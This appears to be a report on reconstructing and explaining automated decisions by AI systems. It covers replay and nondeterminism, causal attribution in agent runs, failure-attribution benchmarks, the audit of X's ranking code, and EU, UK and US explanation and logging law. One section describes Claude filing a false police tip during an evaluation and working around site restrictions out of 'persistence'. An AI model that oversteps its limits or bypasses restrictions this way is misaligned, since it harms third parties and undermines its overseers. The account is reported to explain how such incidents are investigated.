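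Guaranteeing identical results for one user can also slow the system for users who don't need them. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together, only one of which required batch invariance. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and total output fell by 56 percent. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in groups of a fixed size, and redoes any part that differs. It checks only the requests that need identical results, and more than half of requests needed no corrections.

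Newer methods have removed most of the slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed, which adds 5.4 to 6.9 percent to the response time. Xin and colleagues let the software use many of its fast routines but stop it from switching between them as the batch changes. Generating each token then takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the batch-invariant modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM.

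Batch invariance is now widely available. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists support for hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose developers built batch invariance into its routines, with what they call minimal overhead. But Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was still used mainly for debugging and verification, and Xin and colleagues still treat it as a mode that operators have to switch on. A lender that runs its own model can switch it on, but one that uses a vendor's model over the internet needs the vendor to do it.

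Batch invariance also doesn't carry over between machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs can significantly change a model's answers, especially for models that reason at length before answering. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, concludes that a replay is valid only with the same hardware and software as the original run. A court case may come years after the decision, when the lender has replaced its servers. To rerun the decision, the lender would need to have kept some of the old servers or find someone who still has them.

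When an exact replay is impossible, the lender can run the unchanged record many times and see how the results vary. Suppose an assistant recommended refusal in March, and 14 of 20 reruns also recommend it. Refusal was then a normal result for this record, but so was approval, which is a good reason to have a person review the case. If none of 300 reruns recommends refusal, its probability is below about 1 percent by the 3/n bound, so the record is probably incomplete or contains an error.

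### What a successful replay proves

A successful replay proves that the stored inputs, model and settings are enough to produce the output. The more specific the matching output, the more strongly it suggests that the record is correct. Many different inputs would lead to a refusal, so getting "refused" again is weak evidence. Getting the same probability to ten decimal places is much stronger evidence, because the wrong model or the wrong income would almost certainly have given a different number.

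Even an exact match does not prove that the record is genuine. A dishonest employee with access to the model could invent inputs, run the model on them and store the result, and this false record would replay perfectly. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence from outside the lender, such as a hash published on the day of the decision or the bureau's own copy of what it sent. Like a hash chain, a replay cannot reveal that an input was false.

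A replay also doesn't explain why the model gave its output. If the lender used a large neural network, an expert could replay the refusal 1,000 times, get 0.23 each time, and still not know whether income or missed payments mattered more. To find out, she would have to change one of them and run the model again.

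## Finding the cause of a decision made in many steps

If a single model made a decision, an expert can change one input, run the model again and see what difference it makes. This is much harder with an agent, because every step can alter the steps that follow.

Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that fetches the bureau file, summarises the applicant's bank statements, looks up the credit policy, drafts a recommendation and calls a tool that records the decision. The agent refuses the applicant. An investigator reads the complete log and finds that the agent looked up last year's policy and left a month's salary out of its summary. She still does not know which mistake led to the refusal. The agent might have refused under the current policy too, or it might have ignored the policy. To identify the cause, she needs to know what the agent would have done without each mistake,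 but the log contains only what it did.

To test such a claim, she has to go back to one step, change it, and let the agent continue from there. But nearly every step an agent takes involves chance, so her answer depends on how she handles that randomness.

### A chain of four steps

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial agent with four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. The labels below are invented to make the example easier to follow.

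1. The agent picks a greeting by tossing a coin. Nothing depends on it.
2. It retrieves a document, also by tossing a coin. A 1 means that the document counts against the applicant.
3. It picks a text format by tossing a coin. Nothing depends on this either.
4. It calls a tool, which copies the retrieval result 90 percent of the time and does the opposite 10 percent of the time.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the run under investigation, both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

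One way to measure a step's effect is to redraw it, let all the later steps draw fresh random numbers, and repeat this many times. If the investigator redraws the retrieval, it comes out as 0 half the time, and so does the tool call. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the greeting also gives −0.50, because every later step, including the retrieval, is redrawn too. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so the investigator could not tell them apart by running more trials.

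The alternative is to redraw one step and keep the original random numbers for the others. A new greeting then doesn't change the outcome, because the retrieval and the tool call stay the same. A new retrieval still changes the outcome by −0.50 on average.

| Step | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
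| Format | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The original randomness gives the right answer here, and an investigator can use it only if somebody recorded it.

### When a decisive step scores zero

Even with the original randomness, the retrieval scores zero in the roughly one run in ten where the tool call did the opposite of what the retrieval indicated. Suppose the retrieval was 1 and the tool call was 0, for an outcome of 0.5. If the investigator changes the retrieval to 0 and keeps the randomness, the tool call again does the opposite and becomes 1. The outcome is still 0.5, so the retrieval appears to have no effect. The retrieval also scores zero on these runs with fresh randomness.

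The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call count equally towards the outcome. When Mahale gave them unequal weights, the exact zeros disappeared. Steps in real systems will rarely count equally, but partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor.

A step can also score zero because it never varies. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing the call would give the same action every time, and its measured effect would be zero even though it carried out the refusal. Mahale therefore wants investigators to report how often redrawing a step changed what the agent did, because if it never did, the zero does not measure the step's effect.

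### Direct and mediated effects

The retrieval has a direct effect on the outcome and a mediated effect through the tool call.

To measure the direct effect, the investigator redraws the retrieval and forces the tool call to repeat its original action. In the original example, the tool call stays at 1 and the outcome is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.75. The direct effect is therefore −0.25. The total effect was −0.50, which leaves −0.25 for the mediated effect. A lender that found a large mediated effect might repair the retrieval and also make the later step check what it receives.

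The direct effect depends on a combination the agent would seldom produce by itself. When the retrieval changes to 0, the tool call would be 1 only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting this figure and, when it is low, treating the mediated effect as a range.

The direct and mediated effects can also oppose each other. A retrieved document might support approving the loan but cause a later check to raise a warning. In another of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated effect is 133 percent of the total, which makes no sense as a share. An investigator should report both effects with their signs rather than a single percentage.

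People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about the cause. An earlier method by Jaineet Shah picks the last step that still makes a detectable difference, which was the tool call in all 60 runs of the four-step chain. Picking the step with the largest effect under the original randomness gave the retrieval in 52 of those runs. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, because the first identifies where the outcome became inevitable and the second identifies whose action made the difference. An applicant who suspects false data would care about the retrieval, while a lender that wants to know where a loan officer could still have stepped in would care about the tool call.

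### Keeping the randomness of a language model

Keeping the original randomness is easy when an agent tosses coins, but not when it writes text. To choose a word at random, the software can lay all the words' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw a number in that range, and take the word it falls on. If an earlier step changes, the probabilities shift, and the same number may fall on a different word, which can change the rest of the text.

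Mahale simulated two sets of artificial probabilities that differed by 18 percent of their total. Reusing the random number gave the same word as often as 63 percent of the time with a vocabulary of 32 words, but as rarely as 0.4 percent of the time with 100,000. A method that compares both sets of probabilities before choosing gave the same word 82 percent of the time, the highest rate possible, whatever the size of the vocabulary. It works only if the lender stored the original probabilities, which Mahale considers the most expensive item to record. Mahale has not tried the method on a language model.

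### What the record has to contain

Mahale sorts records into four levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What an investigator can do | What the record must include |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Oversee the system in general | Technical documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
| L1 | List the steps behind one decision in order | An identifier for the run, the type, input and output of each step, and the fixed rule that produced the decision |
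| L2 | Change one step and rerun the others | Randomness, word probabilities, hardware and software, side effects of tools, and outside data |
| L3 | Defend an attribution when somebody contests it | Records from every company involved, kept for as long as the documentation, and a count of the cases the method could not resolve |

Mahale expects providers to file L0 under the EU AI Act and its logging article. Most monitoring software already reaches L1. An investigator needs L2 to test what caused a decision, and three of its requirements seem to me the most important.

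First, each random number should depend only on the run, the step and the number of the rerun. If it also depends on how many numbers the software has already drawn, one extra draw early on changes all the later ones, and the greeting can look decisive again. Developers can do this without extra work when they design the system, but nobody can add it afterwards. A lender that rents its model over the internet would need the vendor's cooperation, because the vendor's servers draw the numbers.

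The agent must also store all the external information it read and when it read it. If the investigator changes one step and the rerun looks up the current credit policy instead of the one in force in March, she cannot tell whether the step or the policy changed the outcome.

The remaining requirement is a safety rule, because rerunning a decision could send a letter, move money or delete a file a second time. Mahale would have developers declare for each tool whether its effects can be undone. Software that reruns a decision must not run any tool whose effects are irreversible, and must record each step it skips. Otherwise, a reader might assume that the investigator had tested the skipped steps.

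Mahale has not tested any of this on a working system. The paper proposes an experiment on a live, regulated agent to find out whether the signals that monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, point to the steps with the largest effects. Mahale had no access to such an agent and published the plan without results. No provider has tried to meet the requirements, and the cost estimates come from reasoning, not experience. The four-step chain proves that some plausible methods can identify the wrong cause, but it doesn't show how often they do so in practice.

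### How well software finds the faulty step

Most research on agent failures uses a program, usually a language model, to identify the agent and the step responsible from the log of a failed run. This takes less computation than rerunning any part of it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 study by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduced the standard test, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. People labelled the agent and the step at fault in each run. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. Mahale prefers not to rely on the headline accuracy because it averages results from four test settings.

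A program that looks for the cause of a failure can identify the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the faulty step as the earliest one whose error causes the failure. If a summarising agent acts at steps 4, 9 and 15 and makes its mistake at step 9, a program that answers "step 4" gets credit for the agent but not for the step.

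*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) presents a method that traces how errors spread from step to step. It identifies the step that caused a failure more often than the methods it was compared with, but all the methods, including this one, are still markedly worse at identifying the step than the agent responsible.

| Runs in Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
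|---|---|---|
| From hand-built systems | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| From automatically generated systems | 42.1% | 29.4% |

Small differences between methods on this benchmark mean little, because with 184 runs, an accuracy of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

An exact match may be too strict a test in practice. *FALAT* (2026) also gives credit for answers within five steps of the labelled one, and *DeFA* (2026) for answers within one or three. An investigator who reads seven steps instead of 100 saves most of her time, even if the program did not pick the right step.

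A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, does not rely on people to judge what went wrong. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers planted an error in each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. Each of these failures has a decisive step by design, but a real failure may come from several small errors, none of which would have caused it alone. Even with this design, *DeFA* notes that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer.

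Disputes about real decisions are also difficult because nobody may know the right outcome. A program that knows the correct answer to a task can look for the point where the agent departed from it, but the applicant and the lender disagree about whether the refusal was correct. The tests in *BLADE* (2026) come closer to this situation because they withhold the correct answer and remove any information in the files that would reveal where an error was planted.

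These programs can therefore help an investigator decide where to look first. Their answers are not yet accurate enough for a court to treat as evidence of what caused a decision.

### Evidence in several companies' hands

All these methods assume that somebody has the whole log. An automated decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software services and people that several organisations control, as Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026). For the refusal by the lender's agent, the evidence might be spread out like this:

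| Company | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau | The applicant's file as it stood that morning |
| Vendor of the agent | Standing instructions, order of the steps, retrieved documents |
| Developer of the language model | Model version, random numbers, server hardware |
| Lender | Application, bank statements, changes by staff, the letter |

The lender has to answer the applicant's complaint, but it has few of the records an investigator would need to test the cause of the decision. According to Piernot, businesses that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings or any processing of the result.

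Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital group in a similar position. Its patient safety office notices that doctors have been late to follow up on abnormal test results, often in cases where an AI assistant drafted the note. To find out whether the assistant left out recommendations, the office needs records that are split between the vendor's systems and the hospital's.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that every organisation use shared identifiers and a common event format, and record when it hands something over to another. Mahale's version requires either that one company is responsible for the whole run, or that all of them use the same identifier and the documentation lists who holds which part. This would make it possible to match records, but the lender would still need a contract obliging the vendor to hand over its part.

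### What X's published code leaves out

A company may disclose much of its evidence and still leave outsiders unable to trace a decision. The social network X has published much of the code that selects posts for its users' timelines. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the timeline users see and traced each component back to whatever produced it. They also checked that the current system could reach each piece of code, since a published file may be left over from an older version.

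They found 13 dead ends, where live code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. They also sorted components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect.

| Class | What is public | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The 30 weights for ranking posts, all set to 0 in the published code |
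| Interface only | The request and the kind of answer | The model that predicts how a user will react to a post |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

Suppose a paying X user wants to know why hardly anyone saw her reply to a popular post. An auditor can confirm that the reply was not too old. Its score is a weighted sum of 15 predicted reactions, such as likes and reposts, but neither the prediction model nor the weights are public. For people who don't follow her, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56 percent of the original score. Both multipliers are defaults that X can override.

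X has also connected its language model, Grok, to the system. When this part is switched on, Grok labels posts, for example as spam or as violent, and filters can remove posts with certain labels. The published code includes the filters but doesn't define spam. X stores the label for each post, so the decision to remove a post is based on a fixed label. But an auditor who ran Grok on the same post again might get a different one. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that publishing Grok's prompts and weights would not be enough to make the labels reproducible, so an auditor would need the stored label.

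Old code can mislead an investigator too. In 2023, the system multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The code published in 2025 no longer applies these boosts, although parts of them remain in unused files. Someone who searched the files without checking which code still runs could accuse X of a practice it had dropped. Whether a user pays is still one of the inputs to the ranking model, but nobody outside X can tell whether it raises or lowers a post's score, or by how much. The researchers also found 36 references to missing settings in code that the current system never reaches. If they hadn't checked whether that code was still used, they would have counted these references as dead ends.

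The audit describes the published code, and no outsider can confirm that X runs the same code. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had only two substantial updates since it was published. The audit does not cover the rewritten system that X published in a separate repository in January 2026. To explain what happened to one post, an investigator would need the code version and settings from that day, along with the stored predictions and labels.

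### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

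Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. The review covers cases from tests and everyday internal work in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. It notified the agencies but withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason to withhold information, but without it outsiders cannot check most of the reconstruction.

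Reconstructing the Philadelphia case took evidence from both the police and Anthropic. The police had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but had not known where it came from. Anthropic could establish that Claude had sent it, but only the police could confirm that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. If the website's filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent part of those 81 days on a false lead.

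Companies that run agents on a large scale also have to find the relevant log among a vast number of others. After its first search for the cybersecurity incidents missed one, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result is reassuring, but a model reviewing transcripts of closely related models may share their blind spots, and a search only finds the kinds of behaviour it was designed to detect.

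People could disagree about the cause of the false tip, just as they could in Mahale's example. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its review to what it calls "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given. In the Philadelphia case, though, the design of the exercise seems at least as important, since it let a model carry out invented tasks on live websites. To address both possible causes, Anthropic is changing how it trains its models and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

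An investigator could test the two explanations by changing the instructions and rerunning the task many times. She would need a copy of the page as it looked on July 18, with a form that sends nothing to the police, because each rerun on the real website might send them another false tip.

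## Legal duties to explain decisions and keep logs

Investigators could trace the false tip only because the police and Anthropic had both kept records. The law determines whether an organisation must keep such records and tell the person affected what they show. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, but its rights to an explanation come from several statutes, and the AI Act's logging duties start later than any of those rights.

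### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from making decisions about people solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still do so if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

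In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the seemingly large loophole left by the word "solely", which arises because many lenders buy scores from other companies and then make the final decision themselves. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

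In the invented loan case, the lender runs its own model and applies its own cut-off, so Article 22 clearly covers the refusal if no loan officer looks at the file. If an officer does look, whether Article 22 applies depends on what she does. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. A caseworker who has 72 seconds for each file might not meet that standard. The record of what the officer did can therefore determine whether the applicant has these rights.

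### What a sufficient explanation contains

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The national data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. A dispute followed over whether it had done so, and a Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

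The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

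For the refused loan, a letter could meet this standard by stating that the bureau reported two missed payments and that the lender would have approved the application if there had been only one. The GDPR does not specifically require lenders to log each decision, but a lender without a record of the decision will struggle to write such a letter truthfully.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not contain a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

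In earlier national cases that Górski describes, companies had to disclose the categories of data and the main factors, but not their source code or exact parameters, so people could not recalculate their own scores. The 2025 judgment is compatible with that result. It mainly changes who decides what can stay secret, which matters because a company benefits from defining its secrets broadly.

National courts had also disagreed about whether an explanation must cover the individual case. According to Górski, the Amsterdam court of appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only the weights a system uses across all cases. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, had argued in the SCHUFA case that people should also get the reasons for their own result. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment favours the Advocate General's view, because it concerns the procedure a company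 applied to one person's data.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 by automatically blocking drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions and that they seriously affected drivers, who cannot earn money on the platform while blocked.

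The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the accounts were blocked between 2018 and 2022. The most recent of these decisions was therefore more than three years old when the authority announced the fine, and the earliest was about eight. To establish whether a person took part in a decision that old, an investigator needs records that have been kept for as long as the dispute has lasted.

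### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR applies to automated decisions whatever the technology behind them, but it contains few technical requirements. The AI Act sets such requirements for high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for purposes such as assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits, as well as systems that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains these duties for stand-alone systems:

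| Article | Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Provider | December 2, 2027 |
| 13 | Supply instructions that help deployers interpret the output | Provider | December 2, 2027 |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | December 2, 2027 |
| 18 | Keep technical documentation for 10 years | Provider | December 2, 2027 |
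| 19 | Keep logs for at least six months | Provider | December 2, 2027 |
| 26 | Assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep logs for at least six months | Deployer | December 2, 2027 |
| 86 | Explain individual decisions on request | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes reliability a legal duty but does not set a minimum level. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions. The Act also requires accuracy and robustness to remain consistent throughout the system's lifetime, but it does not specify whether an agent that approves three of five identical refund requests is consistent enough. The European Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, but for now a provider chooses its own metric and must defend that choice to the authorities.

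The same article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This rule could apply to a lender whose model keeps learning from the loans it approves, but it may not cover a model that stays fixed until somebody retrains it.

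### A right to an explanation before a duty to keep logs

All these duties would have applied from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them. According to its recitals, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. For systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change.

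Mahale argues that this leaves a gap of about sixteen months. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can already demand "clear and meaningful explanations", but the Act does not yet require anyone to keep the logs that could support them. Article 73 has a similar gap. It requires providers to investigate the causes of serious incidents and prohibits them from altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation until they have informed the authorities, but it does not specify which records they should already have.

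The gap may be smaller than it appears, because it is doubtful that Article 86 binds many deployers yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the amendment postponed. A lender could therefore argue that its model will not count as high-risk before December 2027. However, Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the legislators could have postponed it too.

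The lender has a stronger argument under Article 111, which applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2, 2027, only if the design of those systems changes significantly after that date. "Operators" include deployers, and the article makes no exception for the right to an explanation. Read literally, it would exempt lenders from Article 86 for nearly every system they use today. Public authorities could not rely on this exemption indefinitely, since systems intended for them must comply by August 2, 2030.

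Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that one unit of a given type and model is enough for the exemption. If a vendor lawfully sold one copy of a scoring system before the deadline, it can keep selling copies without additional duties as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change. If it does, lenders will have a reason to keep using an old model after drift has made it less accurate.

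Even where Article 86 applies, the deployer must explain only the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, which is less than a reconstruction. Mahale notes that neither explanation covers how the system produced its output. The duty falls on the deployer, although the provider usually knows more about how the system works. For the refused loan, the lender would have to disclose that it rejects anyone whose score is above its cut-off and that missed payments were the main reason. It would not have to explain how a complex model turned the applicant's data into a score of 0.23.

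### What the logs must contain, and for how long

When the logging duty starts, providers will decide most of what their systems log. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system and allow providers and deployers to monitor it. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

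No such list exists for credit, employment or welfare. Mahale argues that a provider could log enough to monitor a system as a whole and still be unable to tell which retrieval or tool call determined a contested decision. National authorities will be able to demand the logs from December 2027, but these may not contain the information they need.

A technical standard could supply the missing detail. If a provider follows an official European standard, authorities will presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write one on logging, but Mahale found that its instructions on content come to 32 words, which refer back to the Act by requiring only that the standard cover everything in Article 12. A draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until August 20, 2026. Such drafts are not public, and the final standard may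 be more specific than the request.

Another weakness is that providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market, but providers and deployers have to keep logs for only six months. Years later, an authority could therefore have a full description of how the lender's system was supposed to work but no logs showing what it did to a particular applicant. If Uber had kept its logs for only six months, most of the evidence of its decisions in 2018 would have been gone before the drivers complained in 2020.

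Six months is only a minimum, however, because the logs must be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A court could decide that a lender should keep them for as long as applicants can challenge a refusal. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep their logs with the documents they hold under financial services law, often for longer. Mahale objects that those rules were not designed to help find the cause of an automated decision.

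Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so when the evidence is split among several companies, none of them has to keep all of it. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. But the Act doesn't require anyone to be able to reconstruct a particular decision.

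### Two readings of Article 86 for credit

Mahale and Górski disagree about whether Article 86 covers a refused loan. Mahale thinks it does, because the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use and Article 86 makes no exception for it. Górski thinks it does not. Under its last paragraph, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski thinks Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive provides it.

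The directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance for the decision. Consumers can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves such processing, so the lender cannot avoid the duty to explain by having a loan officer sign off on each refusal.

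Górski's reading seems better for ordinary consumer loans, because the directive's right is at least as extensive as the one in Article 86. But Article 86 gives way only "to the extent" that another right exists, so it still has some role in lending. The directive does not cover mortgages, for example. If a bank's software recommends refusing a mortgage and an employee seriously considers the application before agreeing, the GDPR's right may not apply either, because the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 could then provide the applicant's only right to an explanation under EU law.

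The disagreement matters less than it first appears for the applicant in the invented case, because she can rely on the directive if she lives in the EU, and on the GDPR as well if no person took a meaningful part in the refusal. However, none of these laws yet guarantees that the lender has kept a complete record of what happened.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when new provisions replaced Article 22 of the British version. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide certain safeguards, and no longer need to rely on one of the old exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

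Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the decisions it has made about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article doesn't specify how detailed the information must be. The rules apply when there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an applicant may again need to know what the loan officer did. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them.

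Public bodies also have an older duty to inquire. In 1976, in a dispute over schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to decide properly. Unlike a right to an explanation, this duty applies before the decision is made. A welfare agency that stopped someone's payments because of a flag, without checking whether the data behind it were right, might therefore have acted unlawfully even if it later explained the decision well.

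In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data. The judges found the refusal understandable but held that it did not release the police from their own legal duty to promote equality. A public body that cannot get such information from a vendor may have to test the system itself or buy a different one.

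### The United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its credit rules are older and in some ways more specific than Europe's. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or her failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the bureau's guidance.

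The reasons a lender gives an applicant can still be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. A lender that uses a scorecard may choose its reasons in several ways, such as picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed.

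In another invented case, an applicant needs 55 points to get a loan and receives 45, of which 20 are for her payment history and 25 for her income.

| Compared with | Average for payment history | Average for income | Her largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 | 30 | Payment history, by 15 points |
| Applicants who just passed | 22 | 33 | Income, by 8 points |

The lender could truthfully name either factor as the main one. The choice of baseline affects these reasons just as it affects Shapley values, and the applicant would not know which baseline the lender had used. If a stranger's missed payment had lowered her score, only the first comparison would draw her attention to it.

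Federal law partly makes up for this. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute its contents. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute. An applicant can therefore find a false entry without understanding the lender's model. This protection depends on how well the bureau investigates, and the CFPB's findings about Equifax suggest that investigations can be poor.

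Regulation B also requires lenders to keep certain records for 25 months after notifying a consumer applicant, including the application, the information used to evaluate it and the reasons given. This period is more than four times the minimum in the AI Act, and the records cover the content of the decision. But applicants have up to five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the evidence may be gone while they can still sue. The rule also doesn't specifically require lenders to keep the version of the model they used.

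States have added rules for other decisions. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Privacy regulations that the state adopted in 2025 cover businesses that use technology to replace or largely replace human judgment in significant decisions. These businesses must explain the technology's logic and the outcome to people who ask, and those already using such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply. Loan applicants may gain little, because the underlying privacy statute exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers.

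### Whether a technical explanation is enough

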